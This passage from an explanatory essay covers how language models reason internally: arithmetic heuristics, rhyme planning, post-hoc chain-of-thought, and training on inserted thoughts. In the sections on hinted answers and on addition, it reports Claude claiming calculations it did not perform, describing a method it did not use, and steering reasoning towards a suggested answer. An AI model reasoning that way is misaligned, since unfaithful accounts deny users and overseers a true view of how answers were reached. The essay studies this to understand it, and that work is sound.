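Gurnee and colleagues find that only a few such words are strongly active at a time, and that many parts of the network read and write them. They compare this to the theory that human conscious thought depends on a shared workspace in the brain, though they take no position on whether models have experiences. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences but struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

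If this is right, the harder kinds of latent reasoning use intermediate results in a form the model could put into words. This may be because the model learned the steps from texts that state them, or because it's efficient for different parts of a network to share one format. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The lens also has trouble with concepts that take more than one token and gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, so it would miss some kinds of computation altogether.

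These studies mostly rely on questions whose intermediate results the researchers know. Yang Wang, Xiao Wang and colleagues instead compare 24 benchmarks by measuring, at each layer, how widely a model spreads its attention and how many of its activations are near zero. Benchmarks that mainly need recall produced different patterns from those that need inference or calculation. The team makes no causal claims, and the benchmarks differ in length and wording, which can change how widely a model spreads its attention. The patterns may help sort benchmarks, but they don't show that a model derived any particular answer.

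### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

The evidence for heuristics is strongest in arithmetic. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of several open models, including Llama 3 8B, that produce the answers to simple arithmetic problems. They found a small set of neurons that each respond to a pattern in the numbers and promote the answers that fit it. One neuron responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to a range of inputs or to a remainder. No single heuristic gives the answer, but more of them promote the right answer than any other. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a general algorithm nor memorised answers. The mechanism was already the main source of correct answers early in training, as one would expect if each heuristic lowers the loss a little by itself.

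Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along separate paths. One path estimated that the sum was around 92, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate were off by slightly more, the answer would be wrong by exactly 10.

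When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They saw nothing inside the model that matched this. Claude could have learned to explain addition from texts that show the working, and to add from the many texts that give only the sum. If so, predicting results taught it a way to calculate that differs from the one people write down.

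The model also uses the path for last digits when the text doesn't write out a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features active when the model had to predict the year of volume 36 in a citation to a journal that began in 1960. The year is $1959+36=1995$. This is a small but clear case of a model reconstructing an unstated step because it helps to predict the next token.

### Whether a set of rules can be reasoning

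Even if these models only apply rules, they may still be adding, because school addition is also a set of rules. It consists of a table of 100 single-digit sums and an instruction for carrying. Knowing that 6 plus 9 is 15 is recall rather than reasoning. The table and the carrying instruction together form a method because the result in one column affects the next and the same table works for every column, however long the numbers are.

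By that standard, Claude's two paths are partly a method. They combine separate results, and Claude reuses one of them in a different kind of text. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe are less like a method, because each points directly to possible answers without using another neuron's result. They may still give the right answer to nearly every sum of the size the model was trained on, but a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with adding ten-digit numbers.

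A network trained only on addition may not learn one procedure for all columns. The single-layer network studied in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) handles each digit separately and uses different algorithms for different positions, so there is little reason to expect it to handle an extra digit without more training. It adds well except in a rare kind of case. Other researchers have trained a small transformer to add and checked that its method is correct. When they put it inside a larger network and trained that network to subtract as well, the larger network reused much of the adding machinery. A set of rules that carries over to a new task in this way can reasonably be called a procedure, whatever its parts look like.

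Whether a collection of heuristics amounts to reasoning depends mostly on how far it generalizes beyond the cases that shaped it and whether its rules build on one another's results. If the training text contains mostly short sums, training to reduce log loss does little to encourage either property. Accuracy on short sums doesn't show whether a model has these properties, because a large enough set of unconnected rules could also get them right.

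Arithmetic may also be unusually well suited to heuristics. Sums change smoothly and their last digits repeat, so a rough estimate and a remainder can replace carrying. Facts about people lack this structure. The name Nadia Hassan-Virtanen gives no clue to Martin Odersky, and no rules about names could link the two without using the fact that her favourite language is Scala.

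## Conclusions written before their justification

A network that adds 36 and 59 has to finish the sum before it writes 95, because the text contains no intermediate steps. Many longer texts also state the result before explaining it. A research abstract gives the finding before the paper describes the experiment, mathematicians state a theorem and then prove it, many court judgments open with the outcome, and people who answer questions online often give the answer before their reasons. Training scores the network's prediction of each token from only the text before it, so the network has to predict the conclusion without seeing the justification that follows.

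Some of these conclusions, such as the finding in an abstract, depend on information the network doesn't have. An answer such as 324 follows from the question, but the network would have to do the whole derivation in the forward passes up to that point. The same was true of the answers without working in the parity experiment of Tsilivis and colleagues. In the texts considered here, though, the working follows the answer, and the network trains on that too.

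### The squares problem in both orders

One author solves the squares problem by writing that the difference is $2n+1$, so $n=17$, the larger number is 18, and its square is 324. Another writes 324 first, then explains that the difference is $2n+1$, so $n=17$ and the larger number is 18. The table gives invented losses, in bits, on 17, 18 and 324 for networks that are good at short steps.

| Number | Working first | Answer first, no silent algebra | Answer first, silent algebra |
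|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 324 | 0.03 | 4.95 | 0.07 |
| Total | 0.13 | 5.01 | 0.13 |

When the working comes first, the network gives 17 a probability of 95% and each of the other two numbers 98%. When the answer comes first, a network that uses only the words "perfect squares" again gives 324 a probability of 1 in 31, while one that does the algebra without writing it out gives it 95%.

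The totals for "working first" and "silent algebra" agree because of a rule of probability. With $c$ for the question, $z$ for the working and $x$ for the answer,

$$P(z \mid c)\,P(x \mid z, c) = P(x \mid c)\,P(z \mid x, c)$$

The working and the answer have the same joint probability whichever comes first, so a perfect predictor has the same total loss in either order, but a network of limited depth may not. If the answer comes first and the network can't do the algebra in one forward pass, nearly all of its loss falls on the answer token, and it can lower that loss only by recalling the answer or finding a shortcut.

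Once 324 is in the text, the working is easy to predict, even for a network that could not have produced 324. The network can solve $2n+1=35$, or it can work backwards by taking the square root of 324 and subtracting one. Both methods give 17, the number the author wrote, so the log loss doesn't favour either.

The routes give different results when a model writes its own text and its guess replaces the recorded answer. Suppose it guesses 400. Solving the equation still gives 17, which visibly contradicts the guess. Working backwards from the guess gives 20 and 19, which looks correct unless the reader checks that $400-361$ is 39 rather than 35. A model can therefore learn from correct texts how to write convincing support for a wrong answer.

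### Two training pressures

In the answer-first text, the loss on 324 directly rewards the network for working out the answer. The losses on 17 and 18 can also affect what the network computes before it reaches 324, because later positions can read the activations of earlier ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate these effects. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ the network's parameters as used at position $i$. The gradient, which tells training how to adjust the parameters, is

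$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ reward the computation at a position for predicting the next token, and the terms with $j>i$ reward it for helping to predict later tokens.

In the squares problem, the later terms give the network little incentive to find $n$ early, since it can work back from 324 later. They matter more when the conclusion reveals less. Suppose a text contains the question "Is 91 prime?" and the answer "No, it is 7 times 13". The "No" doesn't reveal the 7. A network that finds the factor while reading the question can use it to predict both the verdict and the reason, though it could also guess the verdict and find the factor afterwards.

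Wu and colleagues use "pre-caching" to mean that a network computes something at one position because it will help at a later one. They use "breadcrumbs" for the alternative, that whatever helps to predict the next token also happens to be useful later. To measure the difference, they trained networks without the $j>i$ terms, which they call myopic training, and compared the loss with that of ordinary training.

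The first experiment used an artificial task. Each position held a random number, and the network had to output either that number or the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers $x$. The easiest method is to compute each sine when its number arrives, although the current output doesn't need it. Networks with ordinary training learned to do this even when they had to output the sum only 1% of the time, so that a given sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed. Their error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

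On ordinary text, the effect was small. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached a log loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not see earlier tokens scored 5.33, so the myopic model still got about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues also trained a model only to predict the next token, using an ordinary model's activations at earlier positions. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, which means that preparing for later tokens does very little harm to GPT-2's prediction of the next one.

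Among models ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in the larger ones. Wu and colleagues started those runs from trained models rather than from scratch, so the comparison is less clean. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, and a benefit limited to an occasional conclusion and its reasons would barely change an average over every token. The study is good evidence that losses on later tokens can shape earlier computation, but weak evidence of how much they do in a model hundreds of times larger.

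Pre-caching also helps to explain the results with filler. Computing a sum at a row of dots does not help a model predict the next dot. In networks that learned multiplication, Wu and colleagues found signs that the use of filler depends on pre-caching.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Researchers have since looked for preparation of this kind inside larger, finished models, often using rhyming couplets, because the last word of a line restricts the words that lead up to it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to write word by word and look for a rhyme at the end.

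When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added features for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. They tried "rabbit" and "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. Next-token prediction rewards such preparation because poets steer each line towards its rhyme, so a good guess at the rhyme makes the words before it easier to predict.

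A comment on LessWrong's copy of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, apparently by one of the researchers, gives a much smaller case. To answer a question with "An astronomer", a model has to know the noun before it can choose "An" over "A". *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* tested a similar case. It counts a model as planning only if a representation of the later word helps to cause both that word and the earlier words that make it fit. Some models met this standard and had features for "accountant" that made them write "an". When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

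Language models encode a coming rhyme more often than they use it. Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* tested models from three open families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three, and more clearly in larger models, but activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information there. A separate study, *What's the plan?*, changed the rhyme in many models by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations. Steering shows that a model will follow a strong enough signal for a rhyme, but patching is a better test of whether it normally uses one. Claude's advance planning of the rhyme "rabbit" is therefore probably not typical of all language models, though the different interventions may explain part of the disagreement between the studies.

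### Working backwards from a hinted answer

Anthropic found a similar process in mathematics, where it is less desirable. When Claude had to take the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the square root of 64, so the step it wrote matched a computation inside the model. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When the prompt included a hint about the final answer, Claude sometimes chose intermediate values that would lead to the hint. In the squares problem, this would be like reading a hint of 400 and writing that $n$ is 19.

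A reader of the Alignment Forum's copy of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* suggested that reasoning towards a hinted answer is a special case of planning ahead, with the hinted number in the role of the rhyme. *What's the plan?* likewise treats rationalising a suggested answer as evidence of planning, because the model must already have the answer when it starts to write. That is right, but the prompt supplied the answer. The experiment shows that a model can aim its reasoning at a given number, but it doesn't show whether a model ever works out a number silently and then writes towards it.

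### Answers readable before the reasoning

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, who made chain-of-thought prompting popular, gave models examples that put the reasoning after the answer. The models did about as well as with no reasoning. The steps helped only if the model could read them before answering, and writing a justification afterwards did not lead those models to work out the answer silently first.

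Newer studies look at the activations of models that write their reasoning before answering. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) four kinds of two-answer question. They trained probes to predict the model's eventual answer from its activations just before the reasoning began. They report the result as an AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

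| Task | AUC (range over five models) | Average gain in accuracy from written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | none |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points |

The final answer was easiest to read in advance on the tasks where reasoning helped least. This pattern does not hold across models on the same task. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from writing out its reasoning, rising from 65% to 90%, and its final answer was also the easiest to read in advance.

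Cox and colleagues then steered the models towards the other answer while the models wrote. This changed the final answer far more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Sometimes the model made up a premise to fit, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Other times it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The researchers acknowledge that part of the effect may come from pushing the answer directly, because they steered at every token, including the final answer. In one model trained to reason at length, the probes had some success but steering rarely changed the answer.

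### Silent derivation or first guess

When a probe can read a model's answer before the written reasoning begins, the model may have worked it out silently. It may also have recalled or guessed the answer, then written the reasoning to support it. Probes can't distinguish these cases, because they show when information about the answer is present but not where it came from.

Hard questions help, because a guess or a recalled answer should usually fail on them. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared two multiple-choice tests. MMLU mostly needs recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that need several steps. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, both trained to write long chains of thought. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways: using a probe, making the model answer at once, and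 having another model read the text so far.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the reader could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues also compared how fast the probe and the reader improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the datasets was weaker for GPT-OSS, where the rates differed by 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

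These results are evidence against the idea that strong models routinely derive hard answers silently and then write out reasoning they didn't need. They don't show where the early answers on MMLU come from. A question about what a historical term means needs no derivation, so recall explains an immediate answer as well as silent reasoning does. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 settled on their MMLU answers later, but this fits both explanations, since a larger model both remembers more and can compute more in one pass.

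Mathematics is a better test, because new problems are harder to answer from memory. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe could predict, before Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B had written anything, whether the model's written reasoning would succeed. The probe was right 60% to 76% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A text classifier that saw only the question and prompt was right 54% to 69% of the time, so much of what the probe detected was probably how hard the question looked. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show that either model already had the answer.

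They also stopped Llama partway through its reasoning and asked for an answer in a few words. At the halfway point, this answer matched the one it eventually gave in only 28 of 100 cases on olympiad problems and 42 on Chinese school problems. This method probably underestimates how early Llama settles on an answer, because the olympiad answers still matched in only 57 cases with 99% of the reasoning written. Even so, the results give no sign that Llama had solved most of these problems before it started writing.

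If a model derives an answer silently, its activations should also contain intermediate results. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) trained transformers with and without written steps. In models trained without them, a probe could not read the answer in the early layers but read it increasingly well through the later ones, as one would expect if the network computed it step by step. In models that had already written out the steps, the probe could read the answer at every layer. Brauer and colleagues found that each value in DeepSeek V3's written working became readable just before the model wrote it, which suggests that the model computed each value only when it was needed.

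One way to test whether a model uses its written reasoning is to change that reasoning. Wang proposes a strict test, in which changing a relevant step should change the answer, but adding the same amount of text without that step should not help. Cox and colleagues ran a simpler test on questions the models had answered correctly. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most a fifth of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But on anachronisms, where the answer could be read almost perfectly in advance, reasoning with a deliberate mistake reversed more than half of the answers in every model. So the written reasoning could still change an answer, for better or worse, even when the model could have given that answer immediately.

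Boppana and colleagues describe a case where DeepSeek-R1 moved from a wrong answer to the right one. The question asked what a line of code would output in Python 3, and the probe showed the model leaning towards the answer for Python 2. Confidence in that answer rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At the 38th step, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and the text and the probe's reading both switched answers at about the same point.

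## Training models on guessed thoughts behind the text

Interrupting a model's reasoning shows when its answer stops changing, but this works only for questions that have an answer. For ordinary text, researchers can insert a guessed thought just before a passage and check whether a network then gives the passage a higher probability. The fall in log loss estimates how much the unstated reasoning helps that network predict the passage, provided that whoever guessed the thought hadn't already read the passage.

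### Hindsight and foresight

A model writes a hindsight thought after reading the passage the thought explains, and a foresight thought after reading only the text before that passage.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a network writes a thought before answering the squares problem. One time in ten the thought contains the algebra, and the network then gives 324 a probability of 95%. Otherwise the thought contains only the fact that the answer is a perfect square, and the network gives 324 a probability of 1 in 31. Averaged over the network's own thoughts, the probability is $0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9/31 = 0.124$. The loss is 3.0 bits, compared with 4.95 bits if the network used only the words "perfect squares".

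Now suppose that another model, which knows the answer, always supplies the algebra. The loss on 324 falls to 0.07 bits, but the network would have written that thought only one time in ten. The thought therefore has its own loss of $-\log_2 0.1 = 3.3$ bits, and leaving this out makes the network look like a much better predictor than it is. The other model could even state "324" outright in the thought.

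Only foresight thoughts count as prediction. Hindsight thoughts can still be good training material, because a network trained on them may learn to write similar thoughts before it sees the continuation. For example, in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a teacher model reads a whole chunk of text and then inserts thoughts at suitable points in it.

### Inferring the thoughts behind mathematical web pages

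Ruan and colleagues account for the cost of the thought explicitly. They model thought and text together, with the thought as the latent variable $z$ in the sum over lines of reasoning. Nobody can add up every possible thought, so they use a hindsight generator $q(z \mid x, c)$, which proposes thoughts after reading the passage $x$, and a lower bound:

$$\log P(x \mid c) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log \frac{P(z \mid c)\,P(x \mid z, c)}{q(z \mid x, c)}\right]$$

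The term $P(z \mid c)$ is the probability of the thought before anyone has seen the passage, so a thought that is hard to come up with lowers the bound. In the invented example, a generator that always proposes the algebra gives a bound of $\log_2(0.1 \times 0.95) = -3.4$, below the true value of $-3.0$. The bound equals the true value when the generator proposes the algebra $0.095/0.124 = 77\%$ of the time, which is the probability, given the answer 324, that the algebra came before it.

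Half of the training examples place the thought after the passage, which teaches the network to infer the thought behind text it has already read. The other half place the thought before the passage, which teaches the same network to think ahead and then predict the text from the thought.

Ruan and colleagues continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 480 million tokens of mathematical web text. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a thought for each passage of about eight sentences. The researchers compared the resulting model with models trained in several other ways on the same total of 8 billion tokens. The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics problems (MATH) and school word problems (GSM8K). The models were allowed to write out their reasoning on both.

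| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of web text, no repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Rephrased documents | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Rephrased documents with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Thoughts and passages, not paired | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| Each passage with its own thought | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The model trained with thoughts did better than one trained on nearly 17 times as much web text. Ruan and colleagues credit most of the gain to pairing each thought with its passage. That fits the GSM8K results, but on MATH the model trained on unpaired thoughts came within 3 points of the full method. Much of the gain on MATH may come from training on a lot of clear mathematical prose by a stronger model. Ruan and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o-mini for missing background knowledge, so some of the thoughts taught the small model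 new facts.

Their bootstrapping loop relies less on the stronger model. GPT-4o-mini writes thoughts only for a starter set of 240 million tokens. The small model then proposes four hindsight thoughts for each new passage and selects one with probability proportional to

$$w = \frac{P(z \mid c)\,P(x \mid z, c)}{q(z \mid x, c)}$$

This weighting favours thoughts that are plausible in advance and make the passage likely, and corrects for how often the generator proposes them. If the generator proposed the algebra and the vague thought equally often, their weights would be $0.095/0.5 = 0.19$ and $0.029/0.5 = 0.058$, so the algebra would be selected 77% of the time, which is the correct share. The researchers train a model on the selected thoughts, use it to write better ones, and repeat.

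On a fixed collection of 1.92 billion tokens, accuracy on MATH rose for three rounds and stayed above that of models trained on the raw text with the same amount of computation. Drawing more candidate thoughts also helped. On GSM8K, accuracy fell over the rounds when the models were tested with only a few examples in the prompt, but not when they were fine-tuned first. The researchers suspect that training on so much mathematical text weakened the models' ability to handle ordinary language.

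### Guessing a word before seeing it

In *ToW* ("thoughts of words"), Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the text before a randomly chosen word, but not the word itself, and asked it to reason about what came next. GPT-4o-mini then compared the guess with the real word and classed the word as exactly predictable, roughly predictable or unpredictable. The researchers skipped trivial words such as "the".

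In their example, Bruce Lee meets a film director at noon, and the lunch lasts 2 hours. The word "Kung-fu", which describes the director, is unpredictable. The length of the lunch is roughly predictable, since lunches last between a few minutes and a few hours. The "2" in the later statement that there was no flight after 2 pm is exactly predictable, because a two-hour lunch that starts at noon ends at 2 pm.

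GPT-4o-mini edits the thoughts after seeing the real word, so the method doesn't rely on foresight alone. When the researchers checked 200 examples by hand, they found that in about a quarter of them GPT-4o-mini had accepted a thought they would have rejected.

Training on 6,000 documents with about 73,000 such notes added raised the average score of five open models on four reasoning benchmarks by 2.7 to 9.0 points, compared with training on the same documents without notes. Llama 3 8B gained most on GSM8K, from 17% to 40%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 14% to 12%. But Llama's GSM8K answers also grew from about 84 tokens to 230, so part of its gain may come from starting to write out its working.

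### Rewarding thoughts that help prediction

A network can try out its own thoughts and keep those that help, instead of copying thoughts from a stronger model. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work by training Mistral 7B, an open model, on two collections of web text. After every token, the network writes several short thoughts. Reinforcement learning makes a thought more probable if the real tokens that follow are more likely after it than after the average thought at that position. The reward covers several tokens because the researchers care more about what the text says next than about its exact next word. A small added component learns how much weight to give the prediction made with the thought, so the network can ignore thoughts that don't help.

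Without fine-tuning on the benchmarks, accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Longer thoughts produced larger gains.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) use a simpler reward in what they call reinforcement pre-training. The model writes a chain of thought, predicts the next token, and receives 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. They trained on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, leaving out tokens that a small model could easily predict. Their 14-billion-parameter model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of thought.

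The table shows how often the model predicted the next token correctly on problems it had not trained on. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was before thinking, so the columns on the right contain only the harder tokens.

| Method | Entropy above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate prediction | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Written reasoning, before training | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
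| Written reasoning, after training | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

This is the most direct measurement of how much foresight thoughts help. A long chain of thought raised accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, about as much as switching to a related 32-billion-parameter model that predicts immediately. The true gain may be larger, because accuracy was still rising with more training, or smaller, because the model that predicted immediately had no extra training on this kind of text.

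A reward of 0 or 1 also differs from log loss. If 54% of proofs continue with a factorial, a model gets the most reward by naming the factorial every time, whereas it minimizes log loss by giving the factorial a probability of 54%.

### One token's reward as a log-likelihood ratio

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replace right or wrong with the change in log probability. With $x$ for the real next token, $c$ for the text so far and $z$ for a thought, the reward is

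$$r(z) = \log \frac{P(x \mid z, c)}{\bar{P}(x \mid c)}$$

The denominator is the prediction without a thought, made by a copy of the network whose parameters are a slow-moving average of the current ones.

Suppose the copy gives 324 a probability of 1 in 31, and the network generates three thoughts. Training multiplies the difference between each reward and the group average by $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the number of thoughts. With three thoughts, this factor is $3/2$.

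| Thought | Probability of 324 | Reward (bits) | Signal used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the algebra | 0.95 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Notes that the answer is a perfect square | 1/31 | 0 | −1.1 |
| Makes a mistake and settles on 400 | 0.005 | −2.7 | −5.1 |

The network becomes more likely to do the algebra in similar places. It also becomes less likely to write the vague thought, which did no harm but was worse than average.

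The prediction without a thought is the same for all three, so it cancels when training subtracts the average. If the copy had given 324 a probability of one half, all the rewards would have been lower, but the last column would have been the same. The baseline shows whether thinking helped, but in the update as published it doesn't affect which thoughts training favours. Training will promote the best thought in a bad set, even if the network would have done better without thinking.

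Hatamizadeh and colleagues rewarded one randomly chosen token per document. Training Qwen3-1.7B, an open 1.7-billion-parameter model, on 170 million tokens this way raised its average score on mathematics and science benchmarks from 34.2% to 43.4%. Ordinary next-token training with the same computation covered 6 billion tokens and reached 38.0%. In a separate comparison with matched computation, the log-ratio reward reached 42.9% and the 0-or-1 reward of Dong and colleagues reached 35.7%. When the researchers limited thoughts to 64 tokens, the average fell to 11.5%.

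For a model with 12 billion parameters, the average rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. After both versions went through the same further training on worked solutions and checked answers, the gap shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. Most of the early advantage apparently came from something the model would have learned in later training anyway, perhaps the habit of reasoning before answering.

### Which tokens gain

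Zelikman and colleagues found that thoughts mainly improved predictions of hard-to-predict tokens. Dong and colleagues found a similar gain in accuracy points at every level of difficulty, but the gain was a larger share of the starting accuracy on the hardest tokens (16%, compared with 8% for the broadest group).

But some tokens, like "mongo", are hard to predict because the preceding text doesn't contain the necessary information. *REER-PT* (2026) notes that some high-loss tokens are arbitrary names, dates or identifiers. It uses the predictability of the real continuation to decide where to insert thoughts, and training on the selected thoughts raised scores on several benchmarks by up to 2.07 points.

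Xu and colleagues' ablations support the distinction. Models did best on GSM8K when trained only on thoughts about exactly predictable words. Adding notes that marked words as unpredictable helped most on tests of whether models make up facts. The model apparently learns from these notes when not to guess.

### Inserted thoughts against plain rephrasing

These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model reasons when it can write out its thoughts. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, 2026) instead measured log loss on ordinary web text with no thoughts in it. This tests whether training on written thoughts improves the predictions a model makes without writing any thoughts.

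They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, plus material that Llama 3.1 8B generated from the same documents. In one version, Llama rephrased each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. In another, it wrote up to 32 thoughts per document, each connecting the text before a given point to the text after it. These are hindsight thoughts because Llama was given the text on both sides of that point.

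The loss was 3.55 with web text alone, 3.41 with rephrasing and about 3.34 with thoughts. Without generated text, a model would need about 1.48 times as much web text to match the loss with rephrasing and 1.80 times as much to match the loss with thoughts. When the researchers joined all the rephrasings of a document into one long document, the multiple for rephrasing was 1.64. Training on thoughts therefore improves silent prediction, but rephrasing, which is not meant to add reasoning, gives about two thirds of the reduction in loss.

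The total reduction of 0.21 is about 0.3 bits per token. Better derivations of the occasional final answer couldn't lower the average that much, so most of the gain probably comes from a better command of language and facts. Kim and colleagues also report that the long documents let them train the models for about five times as many steps before overfitting, and this accounts for much of the advantage over plain rephrasing. They note that Ruan and colleagues saw no reduction in loss on mathematical web text, where reasoning should matter more.

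Llama 3.1 8B was trained on far more text than the small models, so the thoughts it generated may have passed knowledge on to them. Kim and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the improvement, because models five times as large improved more with the same generated text, even though they had less to learn from Llama.

*Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tries to build the benefit of thought tokens into the model's forward pass. It trains the model in stages of increasing difficulty, then uses reinforcement learning in the last stage to return to ordinary next-token prediction without thought tokens. Deng and colleagues similarly removed written arithmetic steps gradually, but *Fast Quiet-STaR* starts from web text that never contained the reasoning steps.

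### Useful thoughts and authors' thoughts

Zelikman and colleagues point out that thoughts give no advantage, in principle, to a model that already predicts text optimally. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the average reward for a thought equals how much it reduces expected log loss. Suppose a network correctly gives the factorial a 54% chance of coming next at the start of the prime-number proof. A thought that raises this to 60% gains 0.15 bits when the factorial does come next and loses 0.20 bits when it doesn't, an average loss of about 0.01 bits.

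A reliable gain from foresight thoughts is evidence that the network wasn't already doing all of the useful reasoning silently. The gain could also come from the extra forward passes, as with filler tokens, but Zelikman and colleagues found that thoughts in words helped much more than a single learned "pause" token had in earlier work. The lack of a gain doesn't show that the network was already reasoning silently. Before training, the model of Dong and colleagues predicted far worse with a chain of thought than without one because it was bad at thinking about next tokens.

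The reward also depends only on how well a thought predicts the text, so the author's reasoning earns no more than any other thought that predicts it equally well. Suppose a network gives the factorial a probability of 20% without thinking. Looking for a number that no small prime divides might raise this to 60%, and recalling that textbooks often use $n!+1$ might raise it to 54%. If the factorial actually appears 54% of the time, the average reward is 0.40 bits for the first thought and 0.41 for the second, although only the first follows a route by which someone might have found the proof.

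In published examples, too, the inserted thoughts may differ from what the author was thinking. One web page that Ruan and colleagues use explains in loose, informal prose how to find the direction in which data vary most. The inserted thought correctly describes the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, but the author may never have thought of them. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the text breaks off after "we can go over some", and the model's reasoning lists words that usually follow, such as "examples", "steps" and "methods". That is a good way to predict the next word, but the author was presumably thinking about vectors.

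## How human experts choose moves: recognition and calculation

Nobody can check a guess about what a web page's author was thinking, but psychologists can come closer with chess players. They can ask strong players to think aloud over a position, limit their time, or test what they remember of the board. They also have an objective measure of skill in the Elo system, which rates players from their results. Beginners are rated below 1000 and grandmasters above 2500, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available points.

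What an imitator has to reconstruct depends on how the expert found the move. The expert may have recognised a familiar kind of position and known what to do, or may have calculated by imagining a move, the opponent's reply, the next move and so on, then judging where each line leads. Psychologists agree that experts do both, but have argued since the 1940s about which accounts for their strength.

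### What masters see in five seconds

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published the founding study in 1946. He gave players unfamiliar positions and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks* lists six grandmasters, four candidate masters, two Dutch women's champions and ten weaker players among them. The grandmasters chose better moves but considered about as many as the others. *Chess Players’ Thinking Revisited* reports that they seldom examined more than 100 continuations.

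The grandmasters turned to the good moves sooner than weaker players did. Gobet reports in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* de Groot's conclusion that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Masters and grandmasters placed nearly every piece correctly. Players one class below master placed about 72%, good amateurs about half, and novices about eight pieces. When researchers scattered the same pieces at random, everyone from master to novice recalled only three or four. So masters remember arrangements of the kind they have met in games, rather than simply having better memories. A later analysis found a small but consistent advantage for experts even on random boards, and the Psychonomic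 Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* attributes this to small familiar groups of pieces that turn up by chance.

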